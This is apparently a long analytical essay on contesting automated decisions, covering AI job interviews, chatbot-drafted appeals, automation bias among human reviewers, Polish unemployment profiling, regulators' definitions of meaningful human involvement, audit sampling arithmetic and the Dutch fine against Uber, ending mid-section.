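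Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had little to lose. Among applicants whom the firm had assigned to an interviewer, 9.7% of those given the AI got job offers, compared with 8.7% of those given a human. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the interview. Those interviewed by the AI found it less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3% compared with 6.0%). eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience as a possible reason for choosing the AI. Someone applying to several call centres may just want the first available slot.

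However, a human recruiter still reviewed every interview and decided whether to make an offer, and applicants knew this. They gave up only a conversation with a recruiter and kept the feature that the American job seekers valued most, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. The 78% doesn't measure how many people would let software decide whether to hire them.

The choice wasn't completely neutral either. If applicants didn't choose within a certain time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. The firm had a sensible reason for the call, since most applicants had never spoken to such an agent. But some probably found it easier to continue with the AI already on the line, which may have raised the 78%.

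Another result says more about uptake. About 22% chose a human when the firm offered them one. When the firm assigned applicants to the AI without offering a choice, about 5% of the interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. If we assume that the groups had similar preferences, as random assignment should ensure, then most people who would have preferred a human went along with the AI when nobody asked them. An employer who saw only the 5% would underestimate the preference for a human more than fourfold. (The 22% may include people with only a slight preference, so not all of them were unhappy with the AI.)

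Choosing can also put people at a disadvantage. Applicants who picked the AI had lower test scores on average, so an employer could infer something about ability from the choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model based on the same experiment. In the model, applicants gain from having the choice if employers ignore it, but if employers treat it as information about ability, weaker applicants do worse than they would if the employer assigned interviewers at random. An applicant who suspects that a request for special treatment will count against her has a good reason not to make one, even if she wants the treatment. The same worry could keep borrowers from contesting a refusal by a bank they hope to use again.

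Human review after a rejection may at least help the employer's reputation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

Contentment explains some of the low uptake, particularly where a human still decides or little is at stake. It doesn't explain well why people leave wrong decisions about benefits, credit or medical care unchallenged. When researchers have asked people why they didn't object, they have mostly cited a lack of knowledge, the effort involved and little hope of success.

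### Are AI tools raising the number of appeals?

Chatbots are good at removing several of these obstacles. They can explain a refusal letter, name the right that applies, find the deadline and draft the appeal in a few minutes. In the example of the 1,000 wrongly refused people, suppose chatbots raise the share who know of their right from 60% to 90%, the share who find out how to challenge the decision from 70% to 95%, and the share who can bear the cost from 50% to 80%. The number who challenge it then rises from 36 to 117. Chatbots don't help people who never noticed the decision or who don't think to ask.

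People use AI to write complaints. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for statistical signs of AI writing in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, many of them about credit reports. They estimated that by late 2024, AI had helped write about 18% of the text. The share was slightly higher in areas with less formal education, which is encouraging because people with less education tend to struggle with paperwork. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied the same complaints and found that those with signs of AI help were more likely to result in some relief.

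This doesn't show that more people complain because of AI. Many of those who used it might have complained anyway, with a worse letter. Complaints to the bureau were also rising steeply before ChatGPT existed. In Medicare Advantage, patients and providers appealed 11.7% of prior authorization refusals in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so the appeal rate did not rise in the first two years that chatbots were widely available. Much better tools have appeared since, so the rate in 2026 can't be inferred from those figures.

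In a more recent jump, the Dutch data protection authority received over 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, more than 75% above the previous year, according to Linklaters' *Dutch data protection authority complaints report 2025*. Formal written complaints rose by 93%, to 5,077, and tips by 65%. AI helps most with written complaints, so their larger increase may partly reflect its use. However, in GRC Report's *Dutch Privacy Complaints Jump 75%*, the authority's chair credits growing awareness of privacy and adds that many organisations at first respond incorrectly when people try to use their rights. The authority could estimate AI's contribution by asking complainants whether they used it or by applying Liang's method to their letters.

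More appeals would also give reviewers more work, not all of it useful. AI makes appealing easier for everyone, including people the agency was right to refuse, and a polished letter makes a weak case harder to recognise. Suppose that at the invented agency, with its 10,000 wrong refusals and 90,000 right ones, AI raises the share of wrongly refused people who appeal from 20% to 40%, and the share of rightly refused people who appeal from 2% to 10%.

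| | Before | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from the wrongly refused | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals from the rightly refused | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| All appeals | 3,800 | 13,000 |
| Overturn rate | 44% | 28% |
| Corrected share | 16% | 32% |

Appeals now correct twice as many errors, but reviewers have more than three times as many files to read. The doubling depends on reviewers still reversing 80% of the wrong refusals they see. If the agency hires nobody and its hurried reviewers catch only 40%, the share of all wrong refusals that get corrected falls back to 16%, and everyone waits longer for an answer.

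## When someone asks for a review, is the decision put right?

For the invented agency, I assumed that reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see, or 40% when they are in a hurry. Real reviewers' success depends partly on whether they have the information, time and authority that meaningful human involvement requires. The information has to include something the system lacked or misread, because someone who looks at the same data will usually reach the same result. Reviewers also need a standard for judging the decision other than the software's threshold, and managers who don't penalise them for disagreeing with the software.

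### One refusal, reviewed twice

Suppose the woman whose bank refused her a loan worked for a company that switched payroll providers in March. Her salary then arrived under a new payer's name, and the bank's model treated the old salary as lost income.

In a token review, an employee opens her case and sees the score, the threshold and the word "refuse". He has forty other cases that day. He can confirm the refusal with one click, but to approve the loan he has to write a justification and get a signature from his manager, who tracks how often he departs from the model. He confirms the refusal, and the bank writes to tell her, accurately, that a member of staff has reviewed her application.

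In a real review, the bank first tells her that irregular income was the main reason for the refusal, and she sends her payslips. The reviewer reads them before looking at the score. The bank's policy is to lend to people who can afford the repayments, and the payslips show that her salary never stopped, so he approves the loan.

| What the reviewer needs | Token review | Real review |
|---|---|---|
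| Information | The data the model used | Her payslips as well |
| Standard | Is the score below the threshold? | Can she afford the repayments? |
| Time | A few minutes | Enough to read what she sent |
| Authority | Needs a manager's signature | Can approve the loan himself |
| Freedom to disagree | The manager counts his departures from the model | Nobody penalises a reasoned change |

A real review can still end in a refusal, for example if the payslips show that her employer had cut her hours. We therefore can't tell from the outcome of a single case whether the review was real.

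### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green doubts that people can do this job reliably even under good conditions. Of the 41 policy documents in the survey, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must be free to use their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Twelve of the laws restricting automated decisions explicitly let people ask for human intervention afterwards. All of them rely on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong.

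Much of the evidence against that assumption concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, when someone follows the system's advice despite evidence against it. A loan reviewer makes an error of omission if he never asks about the missing salary because the software didn't flag it, and an error of commission if he confirms the refusal even though he has the payslips in front of him.

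In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations don't reliably help either, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also points out that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, yet then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

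People sometimes overrule algorithms, but often for the worse. American judges frequently detain defendants whom a risk assessment tool recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A judge can have good reasons to depart from a score that leaves out relevant facts, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

Green concludes that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because they make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. Green would instead make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

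### What newer experiments found

Green's evidence ends around 2021, but more recent experiments have mostly had similar results. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

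In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened job applicants with the help of simulated AI. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

Expertise and training didn't solve the problem in a small trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult or ignore a chatbot's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

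It's less clear that people defer to software in particular. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and may have been unusually wary. If the finding holds more widely, part of what researchers call automation bias is deference to any advice that looks authoritative. That wouldn't help the woman at the bank much, because her reviewer would still start from someone else's refusal.

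*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. Reviewers therefore seem most likely to help when they have some advantage over the system, such as information it lacks.

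### What the affected person can add

The best reply to Green is that a request for review can bring in evidence from the person affected. In most of these experiments, participants saw a case and a recommendation, and nobody affected by the decision told them what was wrong with it. This resembles routine oversight, in which an employee signs off on one recommendation after another. Someone who asks for a review can send payslips, a doctor's letter or proof that the record belongs to someone else. The reviewer can then check, for example, whether a complicated model had the right income, without having to work out whether the model is reliable in general.

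Requests also change the mix of cases that reviewers see. In the first invented agency, one refusal in ten was wrong, but just over half of the refusals that people appealed were wrong. A reviewer who expects half the cases to contain a mistake has more reason to look for one than an employee who finds nothing wrong in nine cases out of ten.

Some field evidence suggests that better information helps. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.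 Green mentions this study as an exception, but its finding is roughly what we would expect if the reply is right.

Reviews in other fields fit this pattern too. Payslips could show that an averaged Robodebt calculation was wrong, and health insurers probably reverse some decisions because hospitals send missing records on appeal. But a change based on new documents shows that the reviewer can check facts against those documents, which is much easier than recognising a bad model. A payslip would not help the recent immigrant described earlier, whose credit file was accurate but whose short credit history lowered her score.

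Seeing the score may also lead reviewers to give the person's evidence less weight. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its recommendation. A bank could apply this by hiding the score until the reviewer has read the applicant's documents and written down a provisional decision. None of the newer experiments directly tested how an applicant's reply affects the review. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers a set of refusals that includes known mistakes and randomly varying whether they also see the applicant's evidence.

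### Why Polish clerks changed so few profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The software scored answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. It put roughly one third of people in profile III, which shut them out of most training and employment programmes. They had no right of appeal.

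Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 ministry letter cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. A figure published later puts corrections below 4%, so the rate may have risen, but it stayed low.

Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to overrule the software, but they hardly ever did. This is compatible with 0.58% of profiles being changed. In 2014, there were about 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so if each counsellor had profiled that many, 0.58% would amount to one or two changes each.

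Counsellors had little reason to change a profile. Anyone who did had to write a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could inspect. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. The law didn't define who belonged in which profile, so counsellors lacked a clear standard for calling a result wrong. The unemployed person could hardly correct them, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its list of answers. One man told the researchers that he didn't know which profile he had, or even that there were three.

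#### What a low override rate can mean

Someone who saw only the 0.58% might conclude that the software was excellent. Suppose two offices each process 1,000 recommendations.

| | Good system, alert reviewers | Bad system, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations changed | 5 | 5 |
| Right recommendations changed | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
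| Wrong decisions after review | 6 | 196 |

Reviewers in the first office catch half of the errors, and those in the second catch one in forty. A manager could tell the offices apart by mixing 20 recommendations known to be wrong into the normal workload and stopping any resulting decisions before they reach anyone. The alert reviewers would catch about ten, and the passive ones would probably catch one or none. Airports test their staff in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

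In Poland, a good system seems an unlikely explanation. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards because the data were unreliable and the ministry had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. Internal documents show that officials adjusted it to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two. They based this split more on budgets and practical considerations than on any estimate of people's chances of finding work.

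But *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that counsellors criticised the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. They could influence the result through the answers they entered. Homelessness, for example, wasn't among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so a counsellor had to pick something else, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the score. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks let the computer decide, while others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

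The 0.58% therefore understates the staff's influence. Their hidden adjustments could help or harm the person, and a central office that counted only recorded overrides would have learned nothing from them about what was wrong with the questionnaire.

A high override rate wouldn't be reassuring either. Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign that human involvement is real. Green objects that if an algorithm needs many corrections, the agency should fix it or stop using it. An agency could also satisfy such guidance by telling staff to change one decision in twenty, whether or not it was wrong.

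### How regulators define meaningful involvement

None of the policies in Green's survey precisely defined meaningful human involvement. Regulators have since tried to be more specific. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, in March 2025 and practical guidance in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025), the draft distinguishes substantive from symbolic oversight and covers human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. At the bank, these would include whether the reviewer understands the model, whether the screen's design encourages him to click "confirm", when in the process he sees the case, and who is responsible if reviews go wrong.

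The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar approach in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It calls for training, explainable decisions, a clear interface, and operators with the right expertise and intentions. These conditions are sensible, but the evidence on explanations and training suggests that a bank could meet several of them and still have reviewers who miss most errors. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, a regulator would have to test them, for instance with planted mistakes.

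Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), whether a decision is solely automated depends on human involvement "in the taking of the decision", so the timing matters. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* explains that, for employers, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A bank that lets software refuse a loan and offers a human review afterwards has still made a solely automated decision, so it must provide the applicant with the legal safeguards.

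The UK regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on these rules on 31 March 2026. It describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). More therefore depends on whether challenges work, and the regulator's own evidence on human involvement isn't encouraging. The ICO examined over 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

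#### When the law requires a clinician

Some American states require a clinician to be involved whenever an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, even if the patient doesn't ask. Since January 2025, California has let only a physician or another qualified health professional make these refusals, and any AI tool an insurer uses must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances. Since September 2025, Texas has barred companies that review medical necessity from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each of these refusals personally before the insurer issues it, using independent judgement and not relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

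These laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, where federal law overrides most state rules, or to employers that fund their own health plans. They could also change, since Congress was considering AI legislation when KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) came out in May.

A clinician's signature alone is also weak evidence of a real review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged the claims and the doctors signed off on them in batches. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine tests and that patients had already received the care. But nobody can exercise medical judgement about a patient in 1.2 seconds. Arizona's wording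 seems to rule out such batches, while a law that required only a doctor's signature would allow them. An insurance regulator could easily check for this by asking how long reviewers spend on each refusal.

### What people want from a review

Organisations and the people affected by their decisions may want different things from a review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Submitters broadly agreed that the ability to contest decisions exists to protect individuals, and that challenges to algorithms need the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Most submissions came from academics and companies, so they mainly reflect the views of people who might design or run a review process.

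In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and other colleagues later asked members of the public to choose between review processes. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result. They judged human review with participation the fairest, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of a favourable outcome, so satisfaction with a review process isn't evidence of its accuracy.

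For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read a fictional letter saying that their city, with help from an AI system, had found them to be renting illegally and that they could face a penalty of up to €21,750. In the scenario, they had six weeks to object by phone. The researchers based it on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use.

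All participants wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but the explanation was a list of factors with numbers, such as +3.87 for the street and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. One replied, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." If the letter said that the rental licence was the problem, someone whose licence the city had overlooked could clear up the mistake by sending a copy. Proof was much harder to think of for someone who had never rented out the property. In that situation, some participants began to question the system itself, though those who wanted details of its data or design were mainly people who already knew something about AI.

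Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted one who would listen and look for a solution with them. Many also wanted the reviewer to understand AI. They asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city would know far more than they did. An internal review like the bank's would provide a human reviewer but not an independent third party.

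Participants also broadly agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes wasn't their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One thought the city's employees should contest the AI's result before sending anyone a letter. Most would have dealt with their own case first, and some thought they could challenge the system itself only as a group, by comparing cases to find recurring errors. The study used 21 volunteers and an imaginary penalty, so it can't show how common these views are.

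## Do individual challenges correct the system for everyone else?

The reviewer who read the woman's payslips approved her loan, but he didn't change the bank's model. It still treats a salary from a new payroll provider as lost income, so it will also reject her colleagues if they apply, and customers at any other company that changes payroll provider. If he reports the problem to whoever maintains the model, her challenge also reveals a fault that affects other people, but the rules on human review mostly require only that he correct her case.

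### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation lets them down. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change things (voice). Exit can push an organisation to improve by costing it money, but a lost customer doesn't explain what went wrong. Exit can also make things worse if the people who leave are the ones who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which went on performing badly after its most demanding customers had switched to lorries.

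Appealing an automated decision, a form of voice, leaves a file with the wrong decision, the person's objection and the result. When someone opts out beforehand, a form of exit, the software never decides their case, so nobody can later find the mistake it would have made.

Opt-outs can even make a bad model look better. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 500 of them have irregular incomes. The model gets 40% of those 500 cases wrong and 2% of the other 9,500, which makes 390 mistakes and an error rate of 3.9%. Now suppose 300 of the people with irregular incomes hear about the problem and ask for a human decision instead. The model makes 270 mistakes in the remaining 9,700 cases, so its error rate falls to 2.8%, but it still gets 40% of cases wrong among the 200 people with irregular incomes who didn't opt out.

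The bank could avoid this by asking people why they opted out. It could also run the model on their applications without using the result and compare it with the human decision, although someone who has refused automated processing might reasonably object.

### How many cases does it take to find a fault?

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all decisions and an auditor picks n decisions at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being free of the fault, so the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one affected case is therefore:

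1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of decisions with the fault | 30 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

As a rule of thumb, if an error affects a share p of refusals, an auditor needs to check about 3/p randomly chosen files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. For an error that affects 1% of refusals, that is about 300 files, whether the agency refuses 10,000 people or a million.

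This assumes that the auditor recognises the fault in every file that contains it. If the auditor recognises it only half the time, the effective p is halved, and the chance of catching a 1% fault in 300 files drops from 95% to 78%. A single bad case may also look like a one-off slip. If it takes three similar cases before anyone suspects a pattern, 300 files have only a 58% chance of containing them, and raising that chance to 94% takes about 600 files.

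An agency that receives 3,800 appeals a year, like the invented one, can still miss a fault, because the appeals aren't a random sample of its refusals. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 of its 100,000 refusals and also sends the notices to old addresses, so each person affected has only a 0.05% chance of appealing. There is then a 61% chance that none of the 3,800 appeals involves the fault.

Appeals work better when the fault is rare and obvious to the person affected. If the software confuses 20 people with someone who has died, and each has a 20% chance of appealing, at least one will almost certainly appeal.

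| Fault among 100,000 refusals | Found in 300 random files | Found in the year's appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Affects 1,000 people, who rarely learn of the refusal | 95% | 39% |
| Affects 20 people, who know that something is wrong | 6% | 99% |

The best statistical argument for keeping both audits and appeals is that appeals can find faults too rare for an audit of any reasonable size to detect, while audits find common faults even if nobody complains.

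### Finding a fault is not enough

If a fault affects every decision, one case is enough to find it. All of the Robodebt debts lacked a legal basis, so the tribunal's first ruling against averaging could have exposed the fault. But the department ignored the tribunal's rulings. More appeals would not have helped, because the department would have ignored those rulings too.

Even a well-meaning agency can miss a pattern. Suppose a fault accounts for 38 of the 3,800 appeals, and 20 reviewers share the work. Each sees about two such cases a year and fixes them individually. To fix the fault itself, someone has to record the reason for each reversal, count the reasons across all reviewers, and have the authority to get the software changed.

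An agency may also profit from the fault. Revenue at Michigan's unemployment agency rose from $3 million to $69 million under the MiDAS system, according to law professor Aziz Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. A manager who depends on that revenue has little reason to look for a pattern in the complaints.

*The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (Solove, 2023) describes a similar problem in credit reporting. TransUnion, one of the three national bureaus, sold a service that warned lenders if an applicant might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The service compared only first and last names, and it wrongly flagged more than 8,000 people. Sergio Ramirez found out from a salesperson when he tried to buy a car. He could dispute the entry on his own report, but correcting it would have left the name-matching method in place for everyone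 else. Many of the others who were flagged did not know the alert existed.

Ramirez sued on behalf of the whole group. The Supreme Court agreed that TransUnion had broken the law, but ruled that only people whose reports the company had passed to someone else could sue. The others had the false alert in their files, but the Court found that it hadn't yet caused them a concrete injury. Courts can therefore exclude many of the people affected by a system from a lawsuit meant to correct it, before ordering any remedy.

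### The Uber drivers

The Dutch data protection authority's August 2026 fine against Uber shows what a group can do that one person usually can't, and how long it takes.

Uber's software monitored how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. It suspended accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the regulator, to permanent deactivation if they persisted. Drivers who lost access to the app lost their income from it immediately.

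A driver named Brahim Ben Ali and 170 others took the matter to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation. They first needed to know what Uber had recorded about them. In *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), LDH complains that Uber made data on connections, routes and customer comments very hard to obtain and interpret. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association, helped the drivers get the data. In its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), the association says its research showed that Uber deactivated drivers automatically, without warning or a chance to appeal.

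The LDH complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The CNIL receives the collective complaint, which the LDH supplements in 2021 |
| April 2021 | The Dutch authority opens its investigation |
| December 2023 | Fine of €10 million for failures to inform drivers |
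| July 2024 | Fine of €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards |
| August 2026 | Fine of €824.99 million for automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them |

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the starting date, while PersonalData.IO says the drivers complained in 2019. The law firm Taylor Wessing is the source for the start of the Dutch investigation.

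The latest decision concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in the suspensions for suspected fraud or the temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. It treated all of these as solely automated decisions, which Article 22 prohibits with some exceptions.

Uber disputes much of this. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber says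 it discontinued the policies years ago. It has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared in October.

#### What the 126 accounts do and don't count

About 120,000 drivers worked for Uber in Europe around that time, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. The 126 accounts are about 0.1% of that number, but they cover only one year out of five and one reason for deactivation, and exclude temporary suspensions. The total number of drivers affected could be far higher, and the authority hasn't published that total.

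The figure also doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong, since some of the 126 may have been bad drivers whom a human would have removed too. The authority fined Uber for letting software decide and for failing to inform drivers properly, not for making wrong decisions.

The size of the fine depends partly on the size of the company. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide turnover. PPC Land reports that Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, which puts the cap at about €1.78 billion. Uber's fine was a little under half that.

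#### What the group added

If a single driver had complained to Uber, the company could have restored the account without changing its procedure or revealing anything to other drivers. By pooling their data, 171 drivers could show that their cases had something in common, which gave regulators a reason to examine the procedure. The LDH did the legal work and dealt with the authorities, which few drivers could have done while looking for other income. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation such as the LDH to complain for them.

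Because Article 22 is a prohibition, the regulator didn't have to establish how many drivers had asked for human intervention. The 171 complainants were about 0.14% of Uber's European drivers, but the fine concerned a procedure that Uber could apply to all of those drivers.

However, the case took about six years from the complaint to the fine, and the appeal will add to that. Uber had stopped the practice about four years before the fine. The investigation had already begun by then and may have prompted Uber to stop, but there may have been other reasons. Uber is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024 as well. It has said that the Dutch authority dismissed most of the drivers' original claims as unfounded, according to IAPP's *Netherlands' AP fines ride sharing company 10M euro* (2024).

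The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action. A driver who lost income in 2018 may have to wait a decade for any money. A collective complaint to a regulator can be a good way to change a procedure even if it is a poor way to remedy individual cases.

### Can individual rights govern a system?

Huq doubts that individual appeals help much, and thinks they can do harm. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argued for a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. People would be entitled to a system with acceptable error rates and no group bearing an unfair share of the errors, but not to have a human reconsider each result.

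Huq's essay in Psyche uses exam grades to explain why. In 2020, the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for about 175,000 students, partly from their schools' past results. England did something similar for A-levels, its school-leaving exams. Suppose such a formula favours wealthy schools, and students can appeal. Families with money and confidence will appeal more often, and only against grades that seem too low. The students whom the formula favoured will keep their inflated grades, and some of them may persuade a reviewer to raise a grade that was correct. Appeals could then increase both the number of errors and the gap between rich and poor.

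Students in England received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. After four days of protest, and without a formal appeal, the government dropped the grading algorithm and let every student have the grade their teachers had submitted if it was higher. It helped that hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with one another's and with what their teachers had predicted. Such comparison was harder for people in the Robodebt case, who received their letters separately, often years after the supposed overpayment.

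Solove objects more broadly that people can't review the files that many organisations keep on them, and that they lack the expertise to judge an algorithm. Even if they could do both, correcting a credit report wouldn't give them a say in the formula behind the score. Organisations also have little incentive to find their own mistakes. If a credit bureau gets a score wrong, the customer may lose a loan, but the bureau loses almost nothing, and the lender will probably never know. Solove concludes that rights can be at most a "supporting actor", and that the law should require organisations to check their records and decisions without waiting for anyone to complain.

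Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend individual challenges in *The Right to Contest AI*. They noted that American proposals for regulating AI concentrated on system-wide measures, and argued for a right to contest "instead—or really, in addition". They base this right on due process, the principle that people should get notice and a hearing before an authority takes something important from them. Part of the case for due process concerns dignity. A woman whom software has wrongly accused of fraud is owed an answer about her own case, because a later audit finding that the system was wrong 10% of the time wouldn't clear her name.

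How much such a right achieves also depends on how the law designs it. Kaminski and Urban classify systems for contesting decisions by whether they rely on precise rules or general standards, and by whether they emphasise procedure or also establish substantive rights. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision but few details about how to do it. American law on credit card billing errors is much more specific. The card company must acknowledge a dispute within 30 days and resolve it within 90, and it can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A right this specific is easier to use and enforce, although it still depends on the cardholder noticing the error.

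Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that contesting one government decision can also uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. The example of the 20 people confused with the dead supports this for rare faults. But Lyons and colleagues expect individual reviews to miss problems such as bias, which may be invisible in any single case, and suggest audits for those. For example, a borrower can't tell from her own refusal that the model refuses immigrants too often.

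Huq and Solove seem right about systematic errors, at least where the affected people don't know what happened or the reviewers apply the same faulty rule. Huq's claim that human review adds mistakes is less convincing for appeals in general. It draws on research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, that compared human judgement with statistical predictions. But an appellant who sends a missing payslip gives the reviewer information the software didn't have.

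System-level oversight can also fail. Australia's ombudsman could investigate Robodebt as a whole but ended up helping the government defend it, while tribunal members who looked at individual debts got the law right.

#### Individual rights used by a group

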